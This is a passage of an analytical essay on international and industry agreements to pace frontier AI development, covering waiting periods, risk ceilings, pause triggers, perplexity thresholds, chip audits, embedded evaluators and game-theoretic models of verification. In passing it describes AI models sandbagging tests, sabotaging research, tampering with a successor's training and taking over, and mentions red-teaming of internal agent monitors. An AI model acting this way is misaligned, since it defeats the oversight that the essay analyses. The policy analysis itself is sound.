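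Better algorithms weaken the limit too, because they let researchers do more with the same machines. So the group wants the government to measure capabilities as well, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, and to adjust the shares accordingly. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests. The group expects auditors to catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of the deception.

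### Waiting periods before a model helps build its successor

A deal could ration the help that researchers get from AI instead of rationing computers. Proposals of this kind differ mainly in duration. Anthropic is trying 14 days on itself, Amodei wants a law that starts at roughly 60 to 90 days, and AI Futures Project suggests nine months.

Constantin writes that Anthropic's trial began weeks after the company said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and that Amodei calls the period an experiment that may grow longer. Mynavi News explains that the wait gives human researchers time to study a new model before it starts shaping the next one. In the legal version, the wait would apply to any frontier model with a large gain in capability, and the responsible agency could extend it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports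 that Amodei compares the mechanism to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

A wait of 14 days does not set a company back by 14 days, because research goes on with the previous model. Suppose that research runs s times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a wait of w days the company does w days' work at the old speed, and the new model could have done that work in w/s days. The wait therefore costs

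w − w/s = w(1 − 1/s) days.

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait delays the company's research by less than 5 days and a 90-day wait delays it by 30. If the model makes research five times as fast, the delays are about 11 and 72 days. The limit therefore has little effect while AI adds little to research, and the delay approaches the full length of the wait as AI takes over the work.

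People who disagree about the danger might accept the same waiting period because, as AI Futures Project points out, someone who doubts that AI will soon speed up its own development should expect the rule to be only a small burden. Under the group's nine-month version, the public would also probably get each model before the company's own researchers may use it, which would give society some time to react. The rule would also delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

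An auditor can easily record when a model finished training, but will find it harder to decide whether the model's later activity counts as research on AI. Fixing a bug in the software that runs training jobs, for example, might be routine maintenance or might speed up the next model. Exemptions make these decisions harder. Anthropic exempts safety and security work, and Amodei's law would too, within narrow bounds. AI Futures Project would also like exemptions for testing, safety and monitoring, but would drop them if companies abused them. It could instead allow new models to do safety research only on the share of computing power whose results the company must publish.

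Another gap in Amodei's version is that the wait would start only after a large gain in capability, so a company could avoid it by releasing a series of small upgrades. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its wait. The nine-month rule doesn't have this problem, because it covers every model used in AI research, however small the improvement.

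### A ceiling on assessed risk

All of these rules slow work whether or not it is dangerous. Ideally, AI Futures Project would have the government cap the risk directly. Embedded evaluators would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period lead to an existential catastrophe, such as an irreversible takeover by AI. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay below a ceiling, for example 1 per cent a month.

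A company could meet the ceiling in the cheapest way available. If it caught a model trying to pass its aims on to the model's successor, it could withdraw that model, which would help more than slowing everything down. It could adopt a safer but much less efficient design, and its competitors would have reason to do the same. A company with strong evidence of safety could move faster.

The group gets its 1 per cent from an example. It supposes that AI would need 1.5 years at full speed to go from automating all coding to outdoing top human experts at almost everything. Racing through that period would carry a 75 per cent chance of takeover, which regulation could reduce to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies share the risk. If each runs an independent risk of 1 per cent a month, the chance of at least one disaster within n months is

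1 − 0.99³ⁿ.

The cumulative probability is 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or about 40 per cent, after 17 months and 42 per cent after the full 18 months, so the group's "roughly 1%" is sound on its own assumptions. The group's footnote to the figure discusses how to decide when a takeover has happened, but doesn't show the arithmetic. A late sign, such as a billion deaths, may come after governments can no longer respond. An early sign, such as a chief executive being unable to switch off the company's data centre, is vaguer and harder to agree on.

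The example assumes a transition of 1.5 years, but that is how long it takes at full speed, and the policy is meant to make it take longer. The group thinks the United States acting alone could extend it by at most a year or so. If the transition took 30 months, three companies at 1 per cent a month would run a cumulative risk of about 60 per cent. To stay at 40 per cent, each would have to keep below 0.6 per cent a month. Adding companies also raises the total, and five of them at 1 per cent a month would reach 60 per cent in the original 18 months. A ceiling for each company therefore caps the total risk only if it falls as the transition lengthens or as more developers join.

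Even a 1 per cent monthly risk of ending human control over the future is very high by the standards of other industries. The group notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, while 1 per cent a month is roughly one in 73,000 per hour.

Nobody has a reliable way to estimate such numbers. METR has published a risk report on several developers, but without any probabilities. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and a government could press assessors to punish a company it disliked. AI Futures Project concedes both points, and also that a monthly ceiling gives companies little reason to fund safety research that takes years to produce results.

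Amodei's law would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or begins using one internally. thezvi approves but does not know how to specify a report that a determined company could not game. He says that Anthropic itself wrote a safety framework to satisfy SB 53, a California law, and has a separate policy that it actually follows. This shows how a company can comply with a reporting requirement on paper. A numerical ceiling would be stricter, but it would also give the company much more reason to slant its answers.

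### A pause set off by a failed test

A deal could instead leave research alone until somebody finds a specific danger. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a scheme of this kind in five steps:

1. Developers or outside bodies test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or designing biological weapons.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training it.
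3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the safeguards meet set thresholds.

Besides pausing training, developers stop deploying the model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and hold back related research from publication. They therefore cannot release frontier models for anyone to download, since nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy.

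Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree beforehand to pause together. They could all hire the same auditor, whose contracts would allow it to warn every client when one client's model failed. Or a law could require the tests and the pause. The shared auditor seems the most practical option without a law, because the company whose model failed doesn't have to tell its competitors itself.

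The first of OpenAI's two pauses, which lasted two weeks and which it disclosed in August, resembled this scheme without its third step. Early evidence about Astra's cyberattack capabilities helped trigger the pause, but no agreement required other developers to act. With the third step in place, a developer that found a danger would lose less ground by admitting it, and so would have less reason to avoid looking for one.

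Alaga and Schuett's scheme does not define which models count as "similar" to one that fails a test. If a leader's model fails and the rest of the industry argues that its own models are different, the leader stops alone. A competitor could even welcome the failure. The scheme also leaves open the more important question of how dangerous a test result must be to trigger a pause. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold, because a pause is so disruptive, but one that does not miss a dangerous model. In a survey they cite, 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", though most of the disagreement is probably over what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous.

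### Thresholds that require evidence of safety

In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers keep working until a test finds danger. A capability threshold reverses the burden of proof, because a developer that reaches it must stop until it can show that its safeguards are good enough. Amodei and OpenAI both proposed thresholds on 30 November 2026.

Under Amodei's fifth principle, lawmakers could either cap the computing power that companies devote to capabilities or set checkpoints. At a checkpoint, authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that had reached a given capability level without matching safeguards. UA.News reports that he prefers checkpoints and would have an agency decide where to set them. He has not said what the agency should measure.

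In their statement for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman would use perplexity alongside other evaluations to set the thresholds. At the first threshold, the test should be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, which has become harder as models have improved. The statement also calls for a limit on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding.

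Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N.

A lower L means better prediction, and e⁻ᴸ is the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the right token. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives approximate scores on the company's own code. The probabilities in the middle column follow from the formula.

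| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Differences in perplexity look small, but Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities emerge mainly from improving it. Benchmarks become obsolete within a few years, whereas researchers have tracked perplexity since the early language models. He also expects that AI could bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for work on alignment and monitoring to keep up. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. His example is a successor to the current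 monitoring method, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He has not proposed a figure for the limit.

Pachocki admits that the measure has serious problems. Laboratories train and test on different text, so their scores are not comparable. A score does not correspond to any task that people care about. No model can reach zero, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows what the lowest possible score is. Near that score, a tiny improvement could mean a large gain in intelligence.

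Perplexity also misses everything that happens after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the company made great progress in that time by teaching models to reason at length. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. The scores began to fall quickly again only with GPT-5.3, so the measure may suit the current phase better than the last one. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, suspects that the pattern in the scores is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured them. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text.

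A binding limit would also give laboratories, which have always tried to lower perplexity, a reason to make it look high. They could do this by choosing test text that is hard to predict or by leaving more of a model's improvement until after pretraining. An outside body would need to choose the text, keep it secret and adjust for the different ways models split text into tokens.

Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless calls perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. A colleague of hers, writing under the name Tenobrus, thinks it is much better than computing power alone because so much progress comes from using computers more efficiently. thezvi adds that Anthropic says it prefers capability tests but has not named one. Perplexity is probably too narrow to set a limit by itself, but combining it with tests of what finished models can do would make it harder for a company to hide a large advance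 in pretraining.

### Which limits bind early and which bind late

The timing of a limit matters because the United States can't slow down alone for long. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. If China does not join, a slowdown can last about a year in total, so using some of that time early leaves less for later.

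Fixed shares of computing power use up most of that time early, while models are still relatively weak. The group thinks more of it should be saved for later, because it expects the greatest danger when AI is doing most of the research and each new model may be far more capable than the last. Extra months are also more useful then, because more capable models can help with alignment research and with governing the transition.

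A waiting period does better by this standard. In the group's projections, the nine-month rule allows faster progress than the compute shares at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. A well-run risk ceiling would track the danger most closely, since it would hardly restrict a company until its work became risky. When a capability threshold takes effect depends on where the parties set it, and a pause triggered by a failed test could come at any stage.

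There are also reasons to start early. American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a well-resourced state, so building more capable models now would mean that China could steal more capable models. A government that plans to wait might also change its mind or recognise the right moment too late. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. Members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and members disagree about whether to begin aggressive pacing now.

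They do agree on running trials immediately, starting with a rule that reserves 5 to 20 per cent of computing power for published safety research. That seems the right place to begin, because such a trial would use up little of the American lead and would show whether auditors can tell when a company uses its safety share for something else.

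## How compliance is checked and how long a pause can last

Auditors may struggle to tell what a company does with its safety share, and a foreign government knows even less about what happens inside a rival's data centres. Yet each party will keep to a limit only if it expects to learn of another party's breach in time to respond.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how long a party can cheat when nobody checks. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing or stockpiling germ weapons but gives no inspector the right to enter a laboratory. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government joined the treaty and soon expanded its weapons programme behind Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of laboratories and factories. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in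 Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

The United States could accept a ban on biological weapons without checks on compliance because it had already renounced them in 1969 and still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government that paused AI development while its rival secretly continued might have no comparable protection. Current proposals therefore include checks, mainly by inspectors who count chips and audit data centres or by outside evaluators who work inside AI companies.

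### Counting chips and auditing data centres

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a small number of suppliers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases a draft treaty between the United States and China on these facts. The treaty measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used. States would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The ban is strict enough to cover DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

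To enforce these thresholds, governments would first find the chips that already exist, using sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would then track new chips from the factory and monitor what owners do with them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (widely used Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. Inspectors would need continuing physical access at first, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of their work.

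A rough calculation shows why the cut-off is so low. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only a week to reach 10²². To reach 10²⁴ FLOP, a cheat would therefore have to run a small hidden cluster for years or use a large one, which would be much easier to find.

That protection weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would need

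10²⁴/3ⁿ

after n years. The requirement would fall to 10²² after about 4.2 years, when 3ⁿ reaches 100, and the 16 hidden chips could then do in a week what takes them two years now. A single invention can speed this up without warning. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

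The draft treaty therefore also restricts research on algorithms, which chip inspectors cannot see. Scher and colleagues propose that governments check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. They think this is feasible because only thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people have the necessary skills. This is still the weakest part of the scheme, because a researcher can have an idea without using a data centre and not mention it in an interview.

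Chip audits also have trouble establishing what a computation is for. An inspector may be able to tell training from inference, but not whether the inference serves customers or produces training data for the next model. Chip audits are therefore better suited to verifying a full stop than a rule that reserves a minimum share of computing power for safety research.

### What an evaluator inside the company can see

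Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with its successor's training. And much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model and what staff do after an alarm. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

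An evaluator with broad access could check several limits that a chip audit cannot. They could see whether researchers used a new model during its waiting period, or whether work labelled as safety research was really meant to improve capabilities. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment to pace AI development verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

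Outside evaluators can also test a company's defences. METR says one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A later exercise at OpenAI had similar results.

But evaluators can inspect only the companies that admit them. A chip registry has a better chance of finding a secret government laboratory, which would have no evaluators. Evaluators may also miss things inside a company that admits them, because a frontier developer produces far more material than a small team can read. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent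 at all* (2026) reports.

### Embedded evaluation at Anthropic

METR already had considerable access before Amodei's pledge in September. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But the companies kept a say over publication. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

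Publication became the main dispute in the autumn, because companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. Amodei had promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings without such control, and OpenAI had agreed to "editorial independence". The parties also discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

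Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic said the account did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

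Anthropic also drew criticism for choosing Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first named evaluator. Anthropic pays Faculty directly for the work. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Faculty therefore fails the standard in an open letter from evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, which says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

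METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is much stronger. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has also encouraged employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

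Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, examine narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and may publish without permission, subject to redactions. METR's team of six is also small for the job. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience to draw on.

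The first large test was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to a German translation of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR's staff did the work between 12 August and 29 October and saw internal figures on training, computing power and unreleased models. They started a month before Amodei's essay, so the pledge cannot account for all of this access.

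METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR was able to disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the finding that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. A rival deciding whether to slow down would need to know whether that figure was right, and would have to take METR's word for it. The spring report on four companies had involved few important redactions. Deeper access seems to have produced evidence that a company was less willing to let others see.

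### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's first experience with outside investigators showed how much depends on the company's goodwill. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days there studying the Hugging Face attack, but the work took six days over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after reporting gaps. Voluntary access also gives evaluators a reason to be gentle, even if the company never asks them to be. The researchers praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them and stood by their findings, but they also said, according to Reuters, that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

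On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the safety of AI models. Apollo is to work inside the company for four months. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview and may withhold information from it for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire says it will have "deep access" to internal models and systems, without saying what that covers. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October.

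Mother Jones concludes that the arrangement is not independent, because OpenAI controls too much of what the assessors examine and offers each of them different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the magazine's criticism rests mostly on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors and voluntarily allowed them to do useful work. But he finds that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge to match Anthropic on employee-level access, and suspects that OpenAI is retreating from the pledge.

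OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says they fulfill its commitments under the White House accord. They may, since the accord requires outside audits but does not say how companies should conduct them. But complying with the accord doesn't answer the complaint, because Altman made the stronger promise on 12 September, before the accord existed. By the end of November, METR had roughly the access at Anthropic that Amodei had described, apart from model architecture and the other exclusions, while no assessor had such access at OpenAI.

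### Why openness can itself be a danger

Companies resist inspection partly to protect themselves from each other, and states have the same problem in a more serious form. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this problem explains why rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even when both would save money by doing so. A state needs to see enough of its rival's forces to be sure of compliance, but whatever it sees may also help it to attack. If any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would leave the other too exposed, they will not reach a deal, even if both would honour it. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in great-power competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, where the government had reason to fear that weapons inspectors would show its enemies where to strike.

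Verifying an AI agreement can also reveal information that a rival could exploit. A hostile state could use a complete register of chips to identify data centres to bomb or sabotage. Counting missiles doesn't give an inspector a missile, but someone with access to an AI developer's systems might take the model's weights or the method for training a better one. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would lose its lead under their treaty.

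Inspectors can reduce the exposure by reporting less. A device on a chip might reveal only that the chip was not training a large model, and an evaluator can publish a conclusion without the evidence, as METR did in November. The parties then have to trust the device or the evaluator. American companies may be willing to trust METR, but the Chinese government would be very unlikely to accept an American non-profit's word that American laboratories had stopped.

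### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Even a good inspection system takes time to find a breach, and the time available may shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, could sustain an agreement. The model's capability scale runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

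The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up knowledge developed by the leader. In the simplest version, its own research adds a fixed amount a each month, and diffusion closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a) months.

This is longer than the leader's lead when it stopped, which was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. The follower progresses quickly at first, but as it gets closer it has less left to copy, and eventually it must rely on its own slower research. For a follower six months behind to take 12 months to catch up, diffusion must supply about 80 per cent of its initial progress. In Gan's fuller version, where better models also speed up research, the share is 81 per cent.

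A leader could therefore stop alone for up to 12 months without falling behind, though by the end it would have no lead left. Gan also finds that some milder limits raise the risk of catastrophe if the follower keeps racing. In the model, that risk is 80 per cent in a race at full speed. It rises to 97 per cent with a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk, and to 87 per cent with a rule that makes the leader's researchers use older models. Both limits slow the leader late, when its models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up and run a second dangerous programme. Allocating a fixed 5 per cent of computing power to capabilities and 25 per cent to safety lowers the risk to 41 per cent.

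This result challenges AI Futures Project's preference for limits that bind late, at least when China does not join. It depends on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. Without that assumption, the fixed split still does better than the other two, but lowers the risk only from 99 to 86 per cent.

### The shrinking response window

Suppose both countries pause capability research and continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but in Gan's model they keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so research speed doubles every year. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it waits one year, it needs 8.61 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.74 months.

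The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. A rule that inspectors must find any breach within a year would be adequate on the first day of the pause but too slow by month 12, when a breach found after ten months would already have succeeded.

Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring. Each receives 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other fails to respond in time, and 0.6 if it waits while the other breaks out. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each would cheat if nobody were watching. Inspectors discover a secret programme at random, at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country then restarts, which brings both back to the race. Within a window of w months, the cheat escapes discovery with probability e⁻ᵐʷ. Compliance pays at least as well as cheating if

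2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e⁻ᵐʷ) + 3.2 × e⁻ᵐʷ.

This simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032 a month, and halving the window doubles that minimum.

Monitoring costs each country 27m in the same units, and each gains only 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing. Cooperation can be sustained as long as the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than this gain, so m cannot exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The monitoring needed reaches that limit when the follower's catch-up time is 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls below this after month 18.9. By month 24, the monitoring needed would cost each country 1.8, so both governments would rather race.

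The date depends heavily on the terms, as these cases from Gan's 36-month pause show.

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Cooperation supportable until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | month 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.44 | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | never |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | month 10.9 |
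| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 | month 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. The governments will then pay more for monitoring and be less tempted to break out. Month 31.8 differs slightly from the other dates because by then so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a secret programme could catch up.

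Deterrence here is also weaker than it may seem, because at the required level of monitoring, inspectors have only a 32 per cent chance of discovering a breakout in time. That is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed in about two cases out of three. Even with the most monitoring both countries would accept at the start, a breakout would still succeed with probability e^(−0.0556 × 12), or about 51 per cent. A government that thinks a rival's breakout would be a disaster will want a much higher chance of discovering it in time, but in this example the other side would not accept the monitoring needed.

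### What the model assumes and leaves out

Nobody has measured the main inputs. Gan takes the 18-month transition, the follower's lag and the 12-month catch-up time from AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan chose the cost of monitoring and the values that each government places on survival and on control of AI, and says that no evidence guides those two values. The model also leaves out how many inspectors or evaluators it would take to discover a secret programme at a rate of 0.032 a month. Month 18.9 is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast that negotiators could rely on.

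The date when support ends can change a lot under different assumptions. In the main example, the leader has 12 months to get away with its own secret breakout, however late in the pause it begins. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, support ends at month 12.4. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost, though the two could at least begin one at half that cost.

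The disaster risks in the bargaining example are also much lower than those in Gan's model of AI development. With Gan's 80 per cent risk of disaster from a race, a leader that discovered a breach would at first rather keep waiting than restart. The follower would know this, so monitoring could not deter it from a breach. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes less deadly and the threat to restart becomes credible, but support then lasts only until month 10.4.

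A more basic doubt is whether the follower gains much by breaking out. Gan treats the leader's position as lost once the follower passes it. Yet in the same model, a leader that waits out the whole 36 months still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research is so slow. The follower therefore has little to gain from breaking out, and the shrinking window does not matter, unless a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack.

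The model leaves out false alarms, discoveries that one side keeps secret, and renegotiation during the pause. Its monitoring cost covers resources but not the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspections that leaked the leader's methods would also do damage within the model, by speeding up diffusion. Halving diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so faster diffusion would shorten it.

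Gan also assumes that the countries keep adding chips throughout the pause, which shrinks the window. Under that assumption, a five-year pause, as in AI Futures Project's Plan A, would outlast every date in the table. If the parties also agreed to stop adding computing power, the window would stay the same length, and a check such as a chip registry could show whether they had stopped.

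## How concessions are staged

Negotiators often split a bargain into steps, so that each side risks only a little before it sees what the other does. They do this because detecting a breach does not return what the injured side has already handed over. If the United States published its best training methods in return for a Chinese promise to stop large training runs, those methods would stay public even if China broke its promise.

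### Why start small

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, gave the standard argument for staging concessions in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two people each promise $1 million to the Red Cross on condition that the other gives as much. Once one has paid, the other can break the promise and keep their own million. If they pay in many small instalments, each can test the other's good faith while risking only one instalment at a time.

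Charles Osgood, a psychologist, addressed the problem of who goes first in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He proposed that one government should announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule and invite a response without demanding one. If the other side reciprocates, larger concessions follow. The government keeps enough weapons throughout to defend itself in case the other side does not respond. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Eight weeks later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests, although they had been negotiating for years, so his announcement was not the only cause.

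The economist Joel Watson added another reason in *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999). Partners often don't know whether the other intends to cooperate or cheat. If the stakes start low, a cheat may reveal itself while little is at risk, and the honest partners who remain can raise the stakes as their suspicion fades. They have to raise them slowly, because a cheat who expects much higher stakes soon will cooperate until then.

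### Ten steps instead of one

Suppose each side can give the other something that costs 60 to provide and is worth 100 to receive. If both deliver, each gains 100 − 60 = 40. A side that takes delivery and gives nothing gains 100, which is 60 more than it would gain by delivering. A bond, a deposit that a side loses if it cheats, deters this only if it is larger than 60.

If the two sides divide the exchange into ten equal steps, each side gives up 6 when it delivers a step and gains 10 when the other side does. A side that cheats saves only 6 at a time, and a victim that stops at once loses only the 6 it gave up at that step. But no exchanges follow the tenth step, so each side does better by keeping its 6 there. If both foresee this, delivering at the ninth step won't secure delivery at the tenth, so neither has a reason to deliver at the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every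 earlier step, so the deal never starts.

A bond just above 6 prevents this by making the last delivery worthwhile, which gives both sides a reason to reach it. With n equal steps, the bond need only exceed 60/n. The parties can do without a bond if they don't know which step will be the last. If each step leads to another with probability q, honesty is worth 4/(1 − q) and cheating is worth 10, so neither side gains by cheating when q is at least 0.6.

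Staging protects the parties much less when one step is far bigger than the others. If nine steps each require giving up something worth 2 and the tenth something worth 42, the bond must exceed 42. Some concessions also can't be split into smaller steps, since half of a model's weights are useless but a full copy is as good as the original. If a step gives one side a decisive advantage, that side can ignore the bond because nobody can enforce it any longer.

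The example also assumes that each delivery is final. Many arms control concessions are promises to refrain from something or to suspend a penalty, which a government can later withdraw. Suppose one side can take back everything it has given, while the other's deliveries are irreversible. If the first side withdraws after five steps, it saves 30 and keeps what it received, while its partner has spent 30 for nothing. After ten steps it saves 60, as in a single exchange, so a bond of 6 is far too small. Two nuclear bargains show what happens when concessions differ in this way.

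### North Korea's frozen reactors

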